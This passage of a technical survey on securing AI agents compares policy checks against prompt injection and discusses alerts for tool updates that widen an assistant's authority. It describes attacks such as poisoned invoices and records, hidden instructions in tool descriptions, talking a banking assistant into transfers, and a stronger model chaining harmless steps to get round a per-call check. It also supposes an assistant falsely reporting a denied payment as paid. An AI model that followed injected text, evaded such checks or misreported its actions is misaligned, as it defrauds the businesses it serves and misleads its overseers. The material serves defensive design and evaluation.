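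Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four models and four test sets. On AgentDojo, they averaged results across six injection styles. The other test sets include MCPTox, which plants attacks in tool descriptions, and AgentLAB, which spreads an attack over several records that the assistant reads in turn.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns a company's customer-service policy into a flowchart, and a second language model works out which step the assistant has reached and what it should do next. This is not a deterministic check. The software blocks an unauthorised change once, but an assistant that immediately tries again can get it through. PolicyGuide is included because it shows how much completed work depends on guiding the assistant as well as blocking its actions.

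The table shows each score for the unprotected assistant, then the score with the system in place. It includes one model per study. Only rows with the same test set and the same testers are comparable.

| Test set | System and assistant's model | Tested by | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | ActGov, DeepSeek-v4-pro | Zhang and colleagues | 6.1% → 0.0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
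| AgentDojo | Progent, DeepSeek-v4-pro | Zhang and colleagues | 6.1% → 0.8% | 87.8% → 81.6% |
| AgentDojo | Progent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Liao and colleagues | 9.6% → 1.5% | 85.3% → 73.6% |
| AgentDojo | TraceGrant, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Liao and colleagues | 9.6% → 0.0% | 85.3% → 80.7% |
| AgentDojo | ToolFence, Qwen3-max | Li and colleagues | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov, DeepSeek-v4-pro | Zhang and colleagues | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
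| AgentDyn | Progent, DeepSeek-v4-pro | Zhang and colleagues | 8.6% → 1.4% | 76.7% → 21.7% |
| ASB | Progent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Liao and colleagues | 85.0% → 4.0% | 84.0% → 78.3% |
| ASB | TraceGrant, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Liao and colleagues | 85.0% → 0.0% | 84.0% → 80.5% |
| ASB | ToolFence, Qwen3-max | Li and colleagues | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| MCPTox | ToolFence, Qwen3-max | Li and colleagues | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
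| AgentLAB | ToolFence, Qwen3-max | Li and colleagues | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |
| Airline customer service | PolicyGuide, GPT 5.4 | Kang and colleagues | 20.0% → 8.7% | 64.0% → 77.5% |

The table omits PCAS, the earlier version of FORGE, because its best-known result is not one of these two scores. Uchibeke reports that PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models, with no violations in the monitored runs. The remaining 7% therefore presumably failed in some other way, perhaps by leaving the task unfinished. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE let through about as many attacks as a system that tracks data labels, while the assistant completed substantially more tasks.

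Attacks succeeded most often in the table's AgentLAB row, and the rate was even higher, at 38.3%, when the assistant used Llama 3.3 as its model. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can plant false options in the records, or make a harmful action look like a necessary step in the task. ToolFence's reviewing model may then grant an overly broad permission.

PolicyGuide's attack figures come from 20 tasks in which a simulated customer lies to obtain a forbidden change. Each task was run four times, and attacks succeeded in 7 of the 80 runs with PolicyGuide, down from 16 without it. Kang and colleagues report that the assistant prevented 91.3% of the attacks with PolicyGuide, but it already prevented 80% without it.

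A check can also help an assistant finish the user's task during an attack, presumably because injected text distracts the assistant. With TraceGrant, task completion under attack on ASB rose from 42% to 83%.

### One system, several scores

CaMeL plans a task before reading any outside data. In tests without attacks, it completed 75.3% of AgentDojo tasks when Liao and colleagues ran it, 43.1% when Li and colleagues did, and 20.4% when Zhang and colleagues did. The highest and lowest figures both came from DeepSeek models that completed 85% to 88% of the tasks without a defence, so differences between the models explain little of that gap. The way each team connected CaMeL to the tests probably mattered more.

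The version of CaMeL that Zhang and colleagues ran on AgentDyn completed no tasks with any of the four models. CaMeL's design may be unable to handle tasks whose next step depends on what the assistant finds, or the team's adaptation may have broken something. Either way, its 0% attack success rate on AgentDyn is no evidence of how well it would protect a working assistant.

Progent's poor task completion on AgentDyn may also reflect how it was configured. Many of those tasks need permissions that can't be foreseen from the user's request, and Progent lets its operator deny all such additions, approve them all or send them to a person. Zhang and colleagues describe Progent as working from predefined privileges. If they ran it without approving additions, that setting could account for many of the unfinished tasks. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval,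 but that figure may not hold for AgentDyn, where tasks change direction more often.

Even AgentDojo varies from study to study. Liao and colleagues used 949 attack cases, Zhang and colleagues describe a set of 629, and Li and colleagues used 609. Attack success with no defence ranged from 3.1% to 39.9%, mostly because the studies used different models and worded the attacks differently. In each of the three studies that re-ran other teams' systems, the testers concluded that their own system did best overall. They had tuned it more carefully than they could tune the others, so the results for rival systems deserve some caution.

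### Testing the check without relying on the model

Giving hostile proposals straight to the check keeps the model's own resistance to attacks from affecting the result. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence this way. They collected actions that a small model, Qwen3-8B, had proposed during banking tasks and memory-poisoning attacks, and added legitimate proposals and deliberate violations. After setting aside 39 model errors, they had 285 unauthorised and 227 legitimate proposals. They then tightened the rules one condition at a time.

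| What the rules check | Unauthorised proposals allowed, out of 285 |
|---|---|
| The tool | 254 |
| The tool and the source of its arguments | 231 |
| Those, plus the stage of the task | 118 |
| Those, plus the number of uses left | 5 |

ToolFence allowed every legitimate proposal at all four levels. A list of permitted tools stopped only 31 of the 285 violations, so a company that approves tools by name gets little protection once the model is cooperating with an attacker. The two large drops further down occurred partly because the team had added proposals that used a permission at the wrong stage or used it twice, and the conditions on stage and number of uses catch exactly those. The counts show that each condition works, but they don't measure how often real attackers would try each kind of violation.

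The five remaining proposals all came from one banking task. The user's request gave the attacker's account number and described it as a new landlord's, which satisfied the rule that the number had to come from the user. The made-up invoice from Northfield Paper would pass the check for much the same reason.

Attack success rates can also fail to show large differences in protection. When Liao and colleagues removed the contract that TraceGrant writes before each task, attack success on AgentDojo stayed at 0%, but 64% of runs broke the task's requirements, for example by skipping a required step, compared with none for the full system. The fixed attacks weren't strong enough to exploit this weakness.

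### Why assistants finish fewer tasks

An assistant behind a check may finish fewer tasks because the rules are too strict, the rules are mistaken, or the assistant handles a correct denial badly. These problems need different fixes, but a single completion score doesn't separate them.

Li and colleagues tested one kind of strictness on its own by preventing ToolFence from adding permissions after its initial plan. On ASB, with Llama 3.3 under attack, task completion fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% for the same assistant with no defence. Attack success fell only from 5.1% to 4.8%. The missing permission can be an ordinary one, such as searching a drive for the file the user wants to attach.

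Strict checks on arguments reduced task completion much less. Without ToolFence's check on where sensitive arguments came from, completion rose by only 0.7 points, while attack success rose to 24.0%. This suggests letting the accounts assistant look up a wide range of records but strictly checking whom it pays and how much.

Kang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with ToolGuard, which uses fixed code to check airline bookings. The assistant handled 96.9% of forbidden requests correctly with ToolGuard and 86.5% without it, but its success with permitted changes fell from 43.3% to 21.2%. When a task counted only if the assistant got it right in all four attempts, its success with permitted changes was 19.2% with or without ToolGuard. The lost successes were therefore mostly on tasks the assistant had completed only some of the time.

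*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantee depends on people writing correct and complete policies, which is error-prone. The review also warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead Progent to relax its own rules. Such a change needs approval in the version that Shi and colleagues now describe, so the protection depends on how carefully the approver checks it.

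A model that writes the rules can easily get them wrong. In a further test of ActGov, Zhang and colleagues dropped the human review, shortened the process to five rounds and tried three models as rule-writers. The same assistant completed 53.3%, 31.7% or 28.3% of AgentDyn tasks, depending only on which model had written its rules, compared with 60.0% under the reviewed rules. Attack success was between 0.4% and 0.7% in every case, so measuring security alone would have shown no difference between the best rules and the worst.

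The losses were larger on unfamiliar tasks. With rules developed on AgentDojo, the assistant completed 10.0% of AgentDyn tasks. With rules developed on AgentDyn, it completed 22.4% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 75.5% under rules made for AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded in either case. Rules learned from last year's invoices could fail in the same way when a company starts handling refunds, leaving work unfinished without triggering a security alarm.

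TraceGrant's contracts show that a well-formed rule can still be wrong. Liao and colleagues had two independent annotators prepare reference contracts for all 97 AgentDojo tasks. Every model-generated contract passed the automatic structure test, but for the 16 banking tasks, the generated rules about the sources and values of important arguments matched the references only 83.3% of the time. A wrong rule could block a correct payment or permit an incorrect one.

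Finally, even when the rules are right, the assistant may still handle a denial badly. If the policy check denies a payment because a vendor isn't on the approved list, the assistant should tell a clerk, but it might instead repeat the request or report that it had paid. Several of these systems therefore return an explanation with the denial, though a compromised assistant can use it to work out where the limits are.

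The best evidence on this comes from Kang and colleagues' telecom tasks, in which the assistant has to diagnose a customer's problem before changing anything. They counted a task as solved only if the assistant succeeded in all four runs. The unguarded assistant solved 19.3% of tasks. PolicyGuard, which blocks an improper change and reports what is missing, raised this only to 20.2%. PolicyGuide, which gives advice from the start of the conversation, raised it to 61.4%. Most of the required steps come before any change to the customer's account, so advice given only when a change is blocked often comes too late.

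The quality of the advice also mattered. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, Kang and colleagues kept the second model and its schedule but gave it the written policy instead of the flowchart. The assistant succeeded four times on 35.0% of tasks, compared with 67.5% when the second model had the flowchart. The test doesn't isolate recovery, because the assistant also received advice when nothing had gone wrong. The second model also caused 10 of the 18 failures that the team examined, by transferring the customer too early.

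These completion scores overstate how well the assistants followed procedure because they are based on the final result. Kang and colleagues separately checked whether the assistant had completed all the required steps in the right order, including identifying the customer and obtaining consent. Among the unguarded assistant's successful telecom runs, 35.4% met all the requirements, compared with 63.4% for PolicyGuide. An accounts department that requires a delivery record before each payment would need to test whether the assistant checked the record, because it could pay the right supplier the right amount without doing so.

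### The Open Agent Passport contest

Uchibeke's company, APort, runs a public contest called Vault, in which people try to talk an AI banking assistant into making a transfer it shouldn't. A language model conducts the conversation, and the Open Agent Passport (OAP) checks each action the model proposes. The contest has five levels with different rules. By March 2026, it had recorded 1,151 sessions and 4,437 OAP decisions.

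At the easiest level, the rules allowed transfers to anyone, up to high limits. Attackers succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). In 202 attempts the model never proposed a transfer. The other 586 reached the check, which allowed 581 and denied 5. Another seven successes date from before the company had fully connected the check. The check had almost no effect at this level, so the 74.6% measures how often people could persuade the model.

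At the hardest level, attackers made 879 attempts and none succeeded. The model's proposals led to 1,911 decisions, all denials, and nobody won the $5,000 prize. Uchibeke presents the two levels as a natural controlled comparison, in which attacks on the same model and interface succeeded under permissive rules but not under strict ones.

The meaning of the comparison depends on what the strict rules permitted, which Uchibeke describes in two ways. In the main account, they granted no capabilities and set a limit of $0. In a later passage on the study's weaknesses, they allowed transfers to listed recipients within currency limits.

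If the rules granted nothing, no transfer could have gone through, even one the account's owner wanted. The company could have had the same result by removing the transfer tool. The zero would then show that the software called the check whenever the model proposed an action, and that nobody found a way around it. This is a useful test of Anderson's first condition, but it doesn't show that OAP protected an assistant that could still do its job. A list of permitted recipients wouldn't change this if the limit was $0, because the rule would still deny every positive amount.

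The recorded reasons for denial don't fit the main account very well. Under OAP's published algorithm, if a passport lists no capabilities, every well-formed call should fail with the unknown-capability code. The whole contest produced 1,453 denials with that code, and another 150 denials at the hardest level came from malformed requests. That leaves at least 308 of the 1,911 denials at that level with some other reason. A forbidden recipient was the second most common reason across the contest, with 412 denials. The company may have changed the rules partway through, or the passport may have listed transfers but limited them tightly. The published totals don't show which explanation is right.

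Attackers also chose which level to attempt, so the two groups may have differed in skill and persistence. This matters for the 74.6%, which depends on how persuasive people were, but much less for the zero, because better arguments can't change a fixed rule that denies everything. A more serious limitation is that, according to Uchibeke, participants tended to use persuasion rather than attack the software, and they couldn't see the rules. The contest is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who tries to break the connection between the assistant and the check. The check did deny all 173 malformed requests it received, which is some evidence that it fails safely.

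APort ran the contest, operates the product and counted the results. Uchibeke has promised a companion paper with the full method and anonymised data, which would let outsiders determine what the strict rules were.

The contest also has no task-completion score, because nobody counted the transfers that the assistant should have made. The three middle levels might be closer to an ordinary workplace. Subtracting the easiest and hardest levels from the totals leaves 1,940 decisions, of which the check allowed 1,437 and denied 503, so the rules evidently permitted some actions and blocked others, as an accounts policy does. But Uchibeke gives no success rates for those levels. A more informative contest would mix genuine payment requests with fraudulent ones and count how many of each went through.

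## Capability-change alerts: comparing an assistant's authority before and after an update

Researchers usually test a policy check with fixed tools and rules, but in an office both change. A supplier ships a new version of the payment tool, somebody raises a limit, or a developer rewrites the model's instructions. The policy check keeps running with rules written for the old tools. A capability-change alert shows someone whether the updated assistant is allowed to do anything that the approved version was not.

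Detecting that an assistant has changed is much easier than detecting that it has gained authority, since any difference between two files shows a change. But most updates add no authority, and people who have to approve every update may stop reading them. A useful alert therefore has to separate updates that add authority from those that don't.

### Browser extensions and cloud permissions

Browsers have done a version of this for years. When an update to a Chrome extension needs more privilege than the user has granted, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. According to the documentation for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the browser compares the new version's requests with everything the user has ever granted and not revoked, including permissions the extension has since given up. It compares the warning messages attached to the permissions rather than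 the permissions themselves. Some permissions, such as storing data, have no message because Chromium's developers consider them relatively harmless. Others are covered by a message the user has already accepted. For example, an extension that can read the browsing history can add access to the most-visited sites without Chrome asking the user again.

In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes an update that needed control over websites' access to features such as the camera and microphone. Chrome disabled the extension and asked users to approve the new permissions. He lost 50,000 users within days, compared with about 700 on an average day. Losses like this give developers a reason to request broad permissions at the start.

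Chrome's comparison works because its permissions come from a fixed list. Access policies for cloud services are harder to compare because they combine allow statements, deny statements and conditions. In *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova, a program that Amazon Web Services (AWS) built to compare them. Zelkova turns each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. Solvers such as Z3 then look for a request that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If there is none, the new policy is "less-or-equally-permissive".

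In the paper's example, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Y allows every request that X allows, so someone might replace X with Y as a simplification. But Y also lets students read the class roster and strangers read the answers, because its only exception is for students reading the answers.

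Missing values can also make a policy look stricter than it is. One AWS policy they discuss requires a message's source to match a particular topic if the request gives a source. A request that gives no source meets this condition, so anyone can send a message. A program that only searched the policy for suspicious wording could easily miss this.

Zelkova compares two policies and reports whether one is less permissive than the other, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable. It returns "unknown" if it can't handle part of a policy or a solver runs out of time. An alert should treat "incomparable" and "unknown" like "more permissive", since in all three cases the new policy may allow something the old one didn't.

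AWS now sells this comparison to customers in a service called IAM Access Analyzer, which runs on top of Zelkova, according to HCSS's *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020). The most relevant command here, `check-no-new-access`, compares an updated policy with the existing one. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests that security teams automatically approve updates that meet their standards and look more closely at the rest. AWS (2024) added checks for public access and for access to critical resources.

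The accounts policy has three possible answers, so it needs one comparison of which payments can go through without a person and another of which can go through at all. If somebody raises the automatic limit from $10,000 to $20,000, a solver could produce a $15,000 payment to Northfield Paper as an example that used to need a clerk and no longer does. The second comparison would find nothing new, because a clerk could always have approved that payment. The harm bound for automatic payments doesn't change either, since the cap is still $40,000 in any 24 hours. The comparisons also have to include the vendor list, since a new entry adds authority.

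### How a compatible update can add authority

Comparing the rules isn't enough, because a tool can change while the rules that govern it stay the same. *SchemaCaps* gives an example from Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets an assistant run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, the tool `execute_command` accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 also accepted `shell`, an optional field that takes any text and selects the program to interpret the command.

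Developers describe such an update as backward compatible because every call that worked before still works. But a rule about commands may no longer do what its author intended. For example, a rule that blocks `rm`, the Unix command for deleting files, wouldn't block `Remove-Item`, which does the same in PowerShell.

*SchemaCaps* calls an argument "authority-bearing" if its value can determine what the tool acts on, where data goes, on whose behalf the tool acts, or how it runs something. Search filters and page numbers don't qualify. Other real updates added authority-bearing arguments: a web address (`webhookUrl`) in the Firecrawl server's tools, a target project in GitLab's, and a regional server address in Sentry's.

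The formal definition compares sets of calls. Let [S] be all the calls that the approved schema S accepts, and [S′] all those that the new schema accepts. An update is backward compatible if [S] ⊆ [S′], meaning that the new schema accepts everything the old one did. Now let K be the set of arguments that may carry authority, and π_K[S] the combinations of values that those arguments can take in accepted calls. The update is "non-amplifying" if

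π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S].

This inclusion runs in the opposite direction, because compatibility requires that an update remove nothing, while non-amplification requires that it add nothing. The table applies both tests to some possible changes in the payment tool.

| Change to the payment tool | Do all old calls still work? | Does it add authority? |
|---|---|---|
| New optional argument `account` | Yes | Yes |
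| New required argument `account` | No | Yes |
| Largest accepted `amount` rises from $50,000 to $100,000 | Yes | Yes |
| The tool begins to accept fields that its schema doesn't list | Yes | Yes |
| Largest accepted `amount` falls from $50,000 to $20,000 | No | No |

The definition has to account for arguments that a call leaves out. If the schema gives a default, the argument takes that value. Otherwise it takes the value ⊥, meaning the server sets the value. The approved payment tool doesn't list `account` and rejects unlisted fields, so `account` can only be ⊥. After the update it can be ⊥ or any text, so the new set is not a subset of the old one.

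It also has to consider arguments in combination. Suppose a tool requires either an `id` or a `full_path` to identify a file, and an update makes both optional. Checking each argument separately would find no change, because a call could already omit either one. But a call can now omit both and let the server choose the file.

### The re-approval rule

*SchemaCaps* turns the definition into a procedure that runs whenever a server publishes a new version of an approved tool.

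1. If the server's identity has changed, suspend the tool. The identity consists of the command that starts the server and the name that it reports.
2. If somebody has relabelled a previously approved argument as harmless, suspend the tool.
3. If the server no longer labels the tool as read-only, or newly labels it as destructive or as reaching outside systems, suspend it.
4. If the schema is identical, keep the approval, even if the description has changed.
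5. If the old schema links arguments together, as with `id` and `full_path`, or contains a reference that the program can't resolve, suspend the tool because the program can't compare arguments one by one.
6. Examine each argument that the user's own records don't mark as harmless. Suspend the tool if the argument is new and the old schema would have rejected it, if it has become optional, if it newly accepts an empty value, if its default has changed, or if it has disappeared after being required or having a default. Do the same if the tool newly accepts unlisted fields, or if a new argument goes beyond what the old schema allowed in such fields.
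7. For every argument that remains, test whether its new range of values fits inside the old one. Suspend the tool unless the answer is a definite yes.
8. If the tool passes every step, carry the approval over to the new version and record the decision.

When the program suspends a tool, the user can approve the new version, approve it with stricter rules, or refuse it. A later release that fits within the approved schema lifts the suspension.

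The program assumes that every argument carries authority unless the user has marked it as harmless. It ignores the server's description of what an argument does, so a dishonest server can't disguise an argument by giving it an innocent name. Chrome's developers, by contrast, have decided in advance which permissions don't need a warning.

Automatic approvals can't gradually add authority, because each approved version can do only what the previous one could, so the final version can do only what the first could. The team proved this with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A server can't get around the rule by accepting unlisted fields in one release and naming a dangerous field in the next, because the first of those releases would trigger a suspension.

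The proof assumes that each comparison is correct, but the software that makes the comparisons can be wrong. The team's original library gave false assurances in 4 of 17 probes, so they fixed the fault and added a random search for counterexamples. They then generated 600 schema changes simple enough for the correct answers to be known exactly, of which 330 added authority. An earlier version of the rule had silently approved 27 of those, mostly changes that let the server choose a value by removing an argument that was required or had a default. The corrected version approved none of them, and none of the 333 in a second batch from the same generator. However, it also suspended tools for 123 of the 270 changes that added no authority.

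### What 604 releases contained

The team then examined 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. The sample included official reference servers and popular third-party ones. Tools' input schemas changed 1,197 times between consecutive sampled releases. Of these changes, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those (71%) widened something.

Most of the 412 changes are of little concern, such as new filters and page numbers. To find the serious ones, the team first ran a program that looks for suspicious argument names, and it flagged 84 changes. Reviewers confirmed 66 of these and found 10 that the program had missed, so at least 76 of the compatible changes added or widened an authority-bearing argument. The reviewers were members of the team, but two labelled the cases separately before a third settled their disagreements.

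All 84 flagged changes came from third-party servers, and two packages accounted for 62 of them. One of these packages, a server for automating mobile phones, added two file-path arguments to 37 tools. The study therefore shows that some ordinary updates add authority, but not how common this is across all MCP servers.

The same releases allow a comparison of how often different rules would interrupt the user.

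| When the user has to approve an existing tool again | Re-approvals | What passes without a question |
|---|---|---|
| After any change to the tool's definition | 2,004 | Only changes that leave the definition the same |
| After any change to the input schema | 1,197 | New descriptions |
| Unless the new schema accepts only calls that the old one did | 693 | Some changes to defaults and missing values |
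| After a *SchemaCaps* suspension, with no arguments marked harmless | 645 | New descriptions, and schemas that only became stricter |
| Unless every old call still works | 617 | All 412 compatible changes that widened something |

Every rule would also require approval for the 907 tools that the servers added during the period.

The last two rows have nearly the same number of re-approvals but mostly cover different changes. A compatibility rule requires re-approval when an old call might fail, including for 333 changes that only made a tool stricter. *SchemaCaps* allows those without re-approval but requires it for the 412 changes that the compatibility rule misses. Using the name-based program to decide which arguments matter would reduce the re-approvals to 413, but a quarter of the arguments it flagged were harmless, and it missed authority-bearing ones such as `saveScript`.

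Re-approving a tool after any change to its definition requires more questions, partly because 807 of the 2,004 concern only a new description or title. Skipping those questions is risky because an attacker can hide instructions to the model in a tool's description. A company could reasonably follow *SchemaCaps* for most tools but require approval of every new description for the few that can move money. Nobody has yet measured how many of the 645 questions users would consider unnecessary.

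### What existing clients do

To see whether current products ask again, the team built a server that changes one of its tools, a file reader, mid-session. The new version drops a restriction on which files the tool may read and adds a web address, but keeps the same name and description. The team ran four products against this server. It read the source code of VS Code and relied on documentation for Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor.

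None of the six products whose behaviour the team could determine asked the user to approve the widened tool. The team couldn't tell from the documentation whether Claude Desktop and Cursor would ask. The official MCP developer kits for TypeScript and Python passed on a change notice only if the application had registered to receive it. They then sent a call that only the new schema permitted. Vercel's AI SDK has an optional detector that can report that a tool has changed, but not whether its authority grew. Older versions of the scanner mcp-scan compared descriptions, so they missed changes to the schema alone. Newer versions no longer make this comparison.

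For now, a company would have to add the comparison itself. The team's prototype sits between the assistant and the server, hides suspended tools from the model and refuses calls to them. The team replayed six real updates, including those from Desktop Commander, Firecrawl, GitLab and Sentry. The prototype suspended the tool each time, while a compatibility rule let all six updates through.

### Prompts, models and credentials

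An assistant's authority also depends on things that no tool schema contains, such as the credentials it uses and the steps that need a person's approval. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a "bill of materials" for each version of an assistant. It lists the tools and their permissions, the scope of the credentials, the approval steps, the logging, and the model's provider and version. It stores each prompt as a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, so a company can record a change without revealing the prompt. Each property has its own field with a fixed type, so a program can compare two versions and report, for example, that an approval step has disappeared.

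Dutta and Moharir prepared these inventories for 13 open-source agents and introduced 33 changes, such as adding a tool, disabling a log or switching the model's provider. The program identified all 33 correctly, but this was an easy test because the changes were to the same fields that the program compares. If a developer gives the accounts assistant a more powerful bank credential and forgets to update the inventory, the old and new inventories will match and the program will not raise an alert. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations. A company could reduce this risk by filling in the credential fields from the bank's own records.

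*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) takes a simpler approach. It describes open-source software for governing AI agents, which computes a single hash over what Quadri counts as 18 fields (the published list has 19). These include the system prompt, the model, the permitted and forbidden tools, the access level and the role of human approval. The hash leaves out counters and timestamps because they change all the time. If the new hash differs from the approved one, the software looks up the approved version, reports which fields differ and sends the change to a person for review. None of the listed fields is specifically for credentials, so a company would need to track those separately.

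KYA's hash detects that something changed but not whether the assistant's authority grew or shrank, so removing a tool triggers the same review as adding one. This is probably the best available method for prompts, because no solver can establish that one English prompt permits less than another. Rewriting a prompt doesn't change which actions the policy check will allow, though it may change which of them the assistant proposes. Payments can therefore continue while someone reviews a prompt change, but a tool with wider authority should stop until someone approves it. A new model also needs testing, because it may be more capable.

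### A sample alert for the accounts assistant

Suppose the company gets its payment tool from an outside MCP server, and the supplier releases a version that accepts a bank account number. The finance controller might receive this alert.

| Part of the alert | Content |
|---|---|
| What changed | `pay_invoice`, version 2.3 to 2.4. There is a new optional argument, `account`, which can be any text. Version 2.3 rejected calls containing this field. |
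| What it newly permits | Payments to accounts outside the vendor register. Example: $7,200 for a Northfield Paper invoice, sent to an account number copied from the invoice. |
| What the current rules would do | No rule tests `account`. Payments up to $10,000 would go through without a clerk, to a total of $40,000 in any 24 hours. |
| Suspended | `pay_invoice`, since 09:12 today. The assistant can still read invoices, and clerks can still pay through the bank's website. |
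| Who decides | The finance controller, who approved version 2.3. The assistant and the supplier can't lift the suspension. |
| Options | Approve version 2.4 in full, approve it only for calls that leave out `account`, or refuse it. |

This update doesn't change the harm bound, but the risk is very different. With version 2.4, an attacker could collect payment on a fake Northfield invoice, and the policy check would still return "allow".

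The example payment in the second row helps because a controller may not know what an optional text argument is, but will see the problem with paying an account number copied from an invoice. The second option suits a company that needs other improvements in version 2.4. With this option, the enforcement point would deny any call that includes an account number, so the assistant could propose only the calls it could propose before.

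### Changed behaviour behind an unchanged schema

Even then, the controller can't be sure that version 2.4 pays the account on file when a call leaves out `account`. The schema describes only what the tool accepts, so there would be no alert if the supplier's next release sent every payment to a different account without changing the schema. *SchemaCaps* includes such a case in its staged attacks, and the attack succeeded under every rule, including the one that requires re-approval after any change to the definition.

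If the server runs on the company's own machines, the company can hash the software and test each new release before using it. It then has to review every release, including those that change nothing important. If the server runs on the supplier's machines, the company can't see when the software changes.

KYA has the same limitation. Quadri lists three changes that KYA's hash can't detect: a provider updates a model without renaming it, a tool starts returning different data, or someone changes the documents that the assistant searches. KYA does catch one kind of mismatch between an assistant's settings and its behaviour, by recording how often people take part in decisions. If the settings call for a mix of human and automatic decisions but 90% of runs involve no human, KYA flags the difference.

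### When EU law may treat an update as a new system

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess whether the systems comply before selling them or putting them into use, and an update can require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under Article 3(23), a change qualifies if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose.

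An assistant that only processes invoices would usually not be high-risk, but one that also judged customers' creditworthiness would be. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues expected the high-risk rules to apply that August. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed providers' duties under those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

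A company can't tell from wider authority alone whether a change is a substantial modification under the Act. Raising the limit on automatic payments from $10,000 to $20,000 might not count if the original assessment covered payments up to $50,000. Disabling a log could count even though it adds no authority, because the Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs. Nannini and colleagues recommend storing regular snapshots of an assistant's tools, memory and rules, and having a written procedure for deciding whether a change meets the legal definition. A company that already produces capability-change alerts would have much of this record, and could add a line to each alert stating whether the change was foreseen in the original assessment.

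The European Commission's Blue Guide, which explains EU product rules but isn't legally binding, has a similar test for software updates. Updated software counts as a new product if the update changes the original functions or performance in a way the first risk assessment didn't anticipate, it creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. Whoever made the change takes on the manufacturer's duties, so a company that altered a purchased assistant could become responsible for it. Nannini and colleagues point out that this test suits separate updates but not an assistant whose behaviour shifts gradually as it accumulates memory, because there is no single release to assess.

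## Capability evaluations: when the model behind the assistant becomes more able

When a company switches its assistant to a stronger model, a comparison of the two versions may show only a new model name. But the unchanged rules may have worked partly because the old model couldn't find a way around them.

Suppose the accounts assistant can't edit a supplier's bank details, but it can correct a supplier's email address and send suppliers a link for updating their own records. If it changed Northfield Paper's address to an attacker's and then sent the link, the attacker could enter a new account number and receive the next payment meant for Northfield. A check that looked at one call at a time would allow both steps, because each is harmless by itself. An attacker could spell out the steps in a poisoned invoice, but only after learning how this company updates its records. With a stronger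 model, the attacker might only need to supply the goal, because the model could work out the steps from the tools it can see. A stronger model might also find a bug that has been in a payment tool for years but that no earlier model could find.

The harm bound already assumes hostile recommendations, so a stronger model doesn't raise it. However, a stronger model may cause losses outside the bound by finding a route to the bank that avoids the check, changing the data the check uses, or persuading clerks to approve more payments.

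Completing a long series of steps is harder than performing any one of them, and models have recently improved at it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures both abilities in a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of expert-level tasks that each test an isolated skill. It also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. These results show that it is risky to count on an assistant getting stuck partway, though not that Mythos Preview could get past a well-built policy check. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty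 for setting off alarms.

### Capability thresholds as alerts

Few companies that use assistants could run tests like these, but model developers do, and many have published how they will respond to the results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. The policies of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA did not. When a model approaches a threshold, the policies call for tighter security around its weights (the numbers that training produces) and for limits on how people can use it. Nine policies set conditions for stopping a release, and eight for stopping development. Developers revise these policies, so a company should read the current version rather than rely on the December 2025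 comparison.

Regulators have adopted the idea too. METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to set measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so there should always be another level for a later model to cross.

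An announcement that the model has crossed a capability threshold is an alert to any company that uses it. The announcement doesn't cover the company's own tools or rules, so the company has to work out how the new ability affects them.

### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal.

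In November 2025, OpenAI judged a coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be below its High capability threshold but expected later models to cross it soon. On 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. OpenAI explained in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests and safeguards, that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but couldn't rule it out. It had set "canary thresholds" on three tests, and this was the first model to pass them all.

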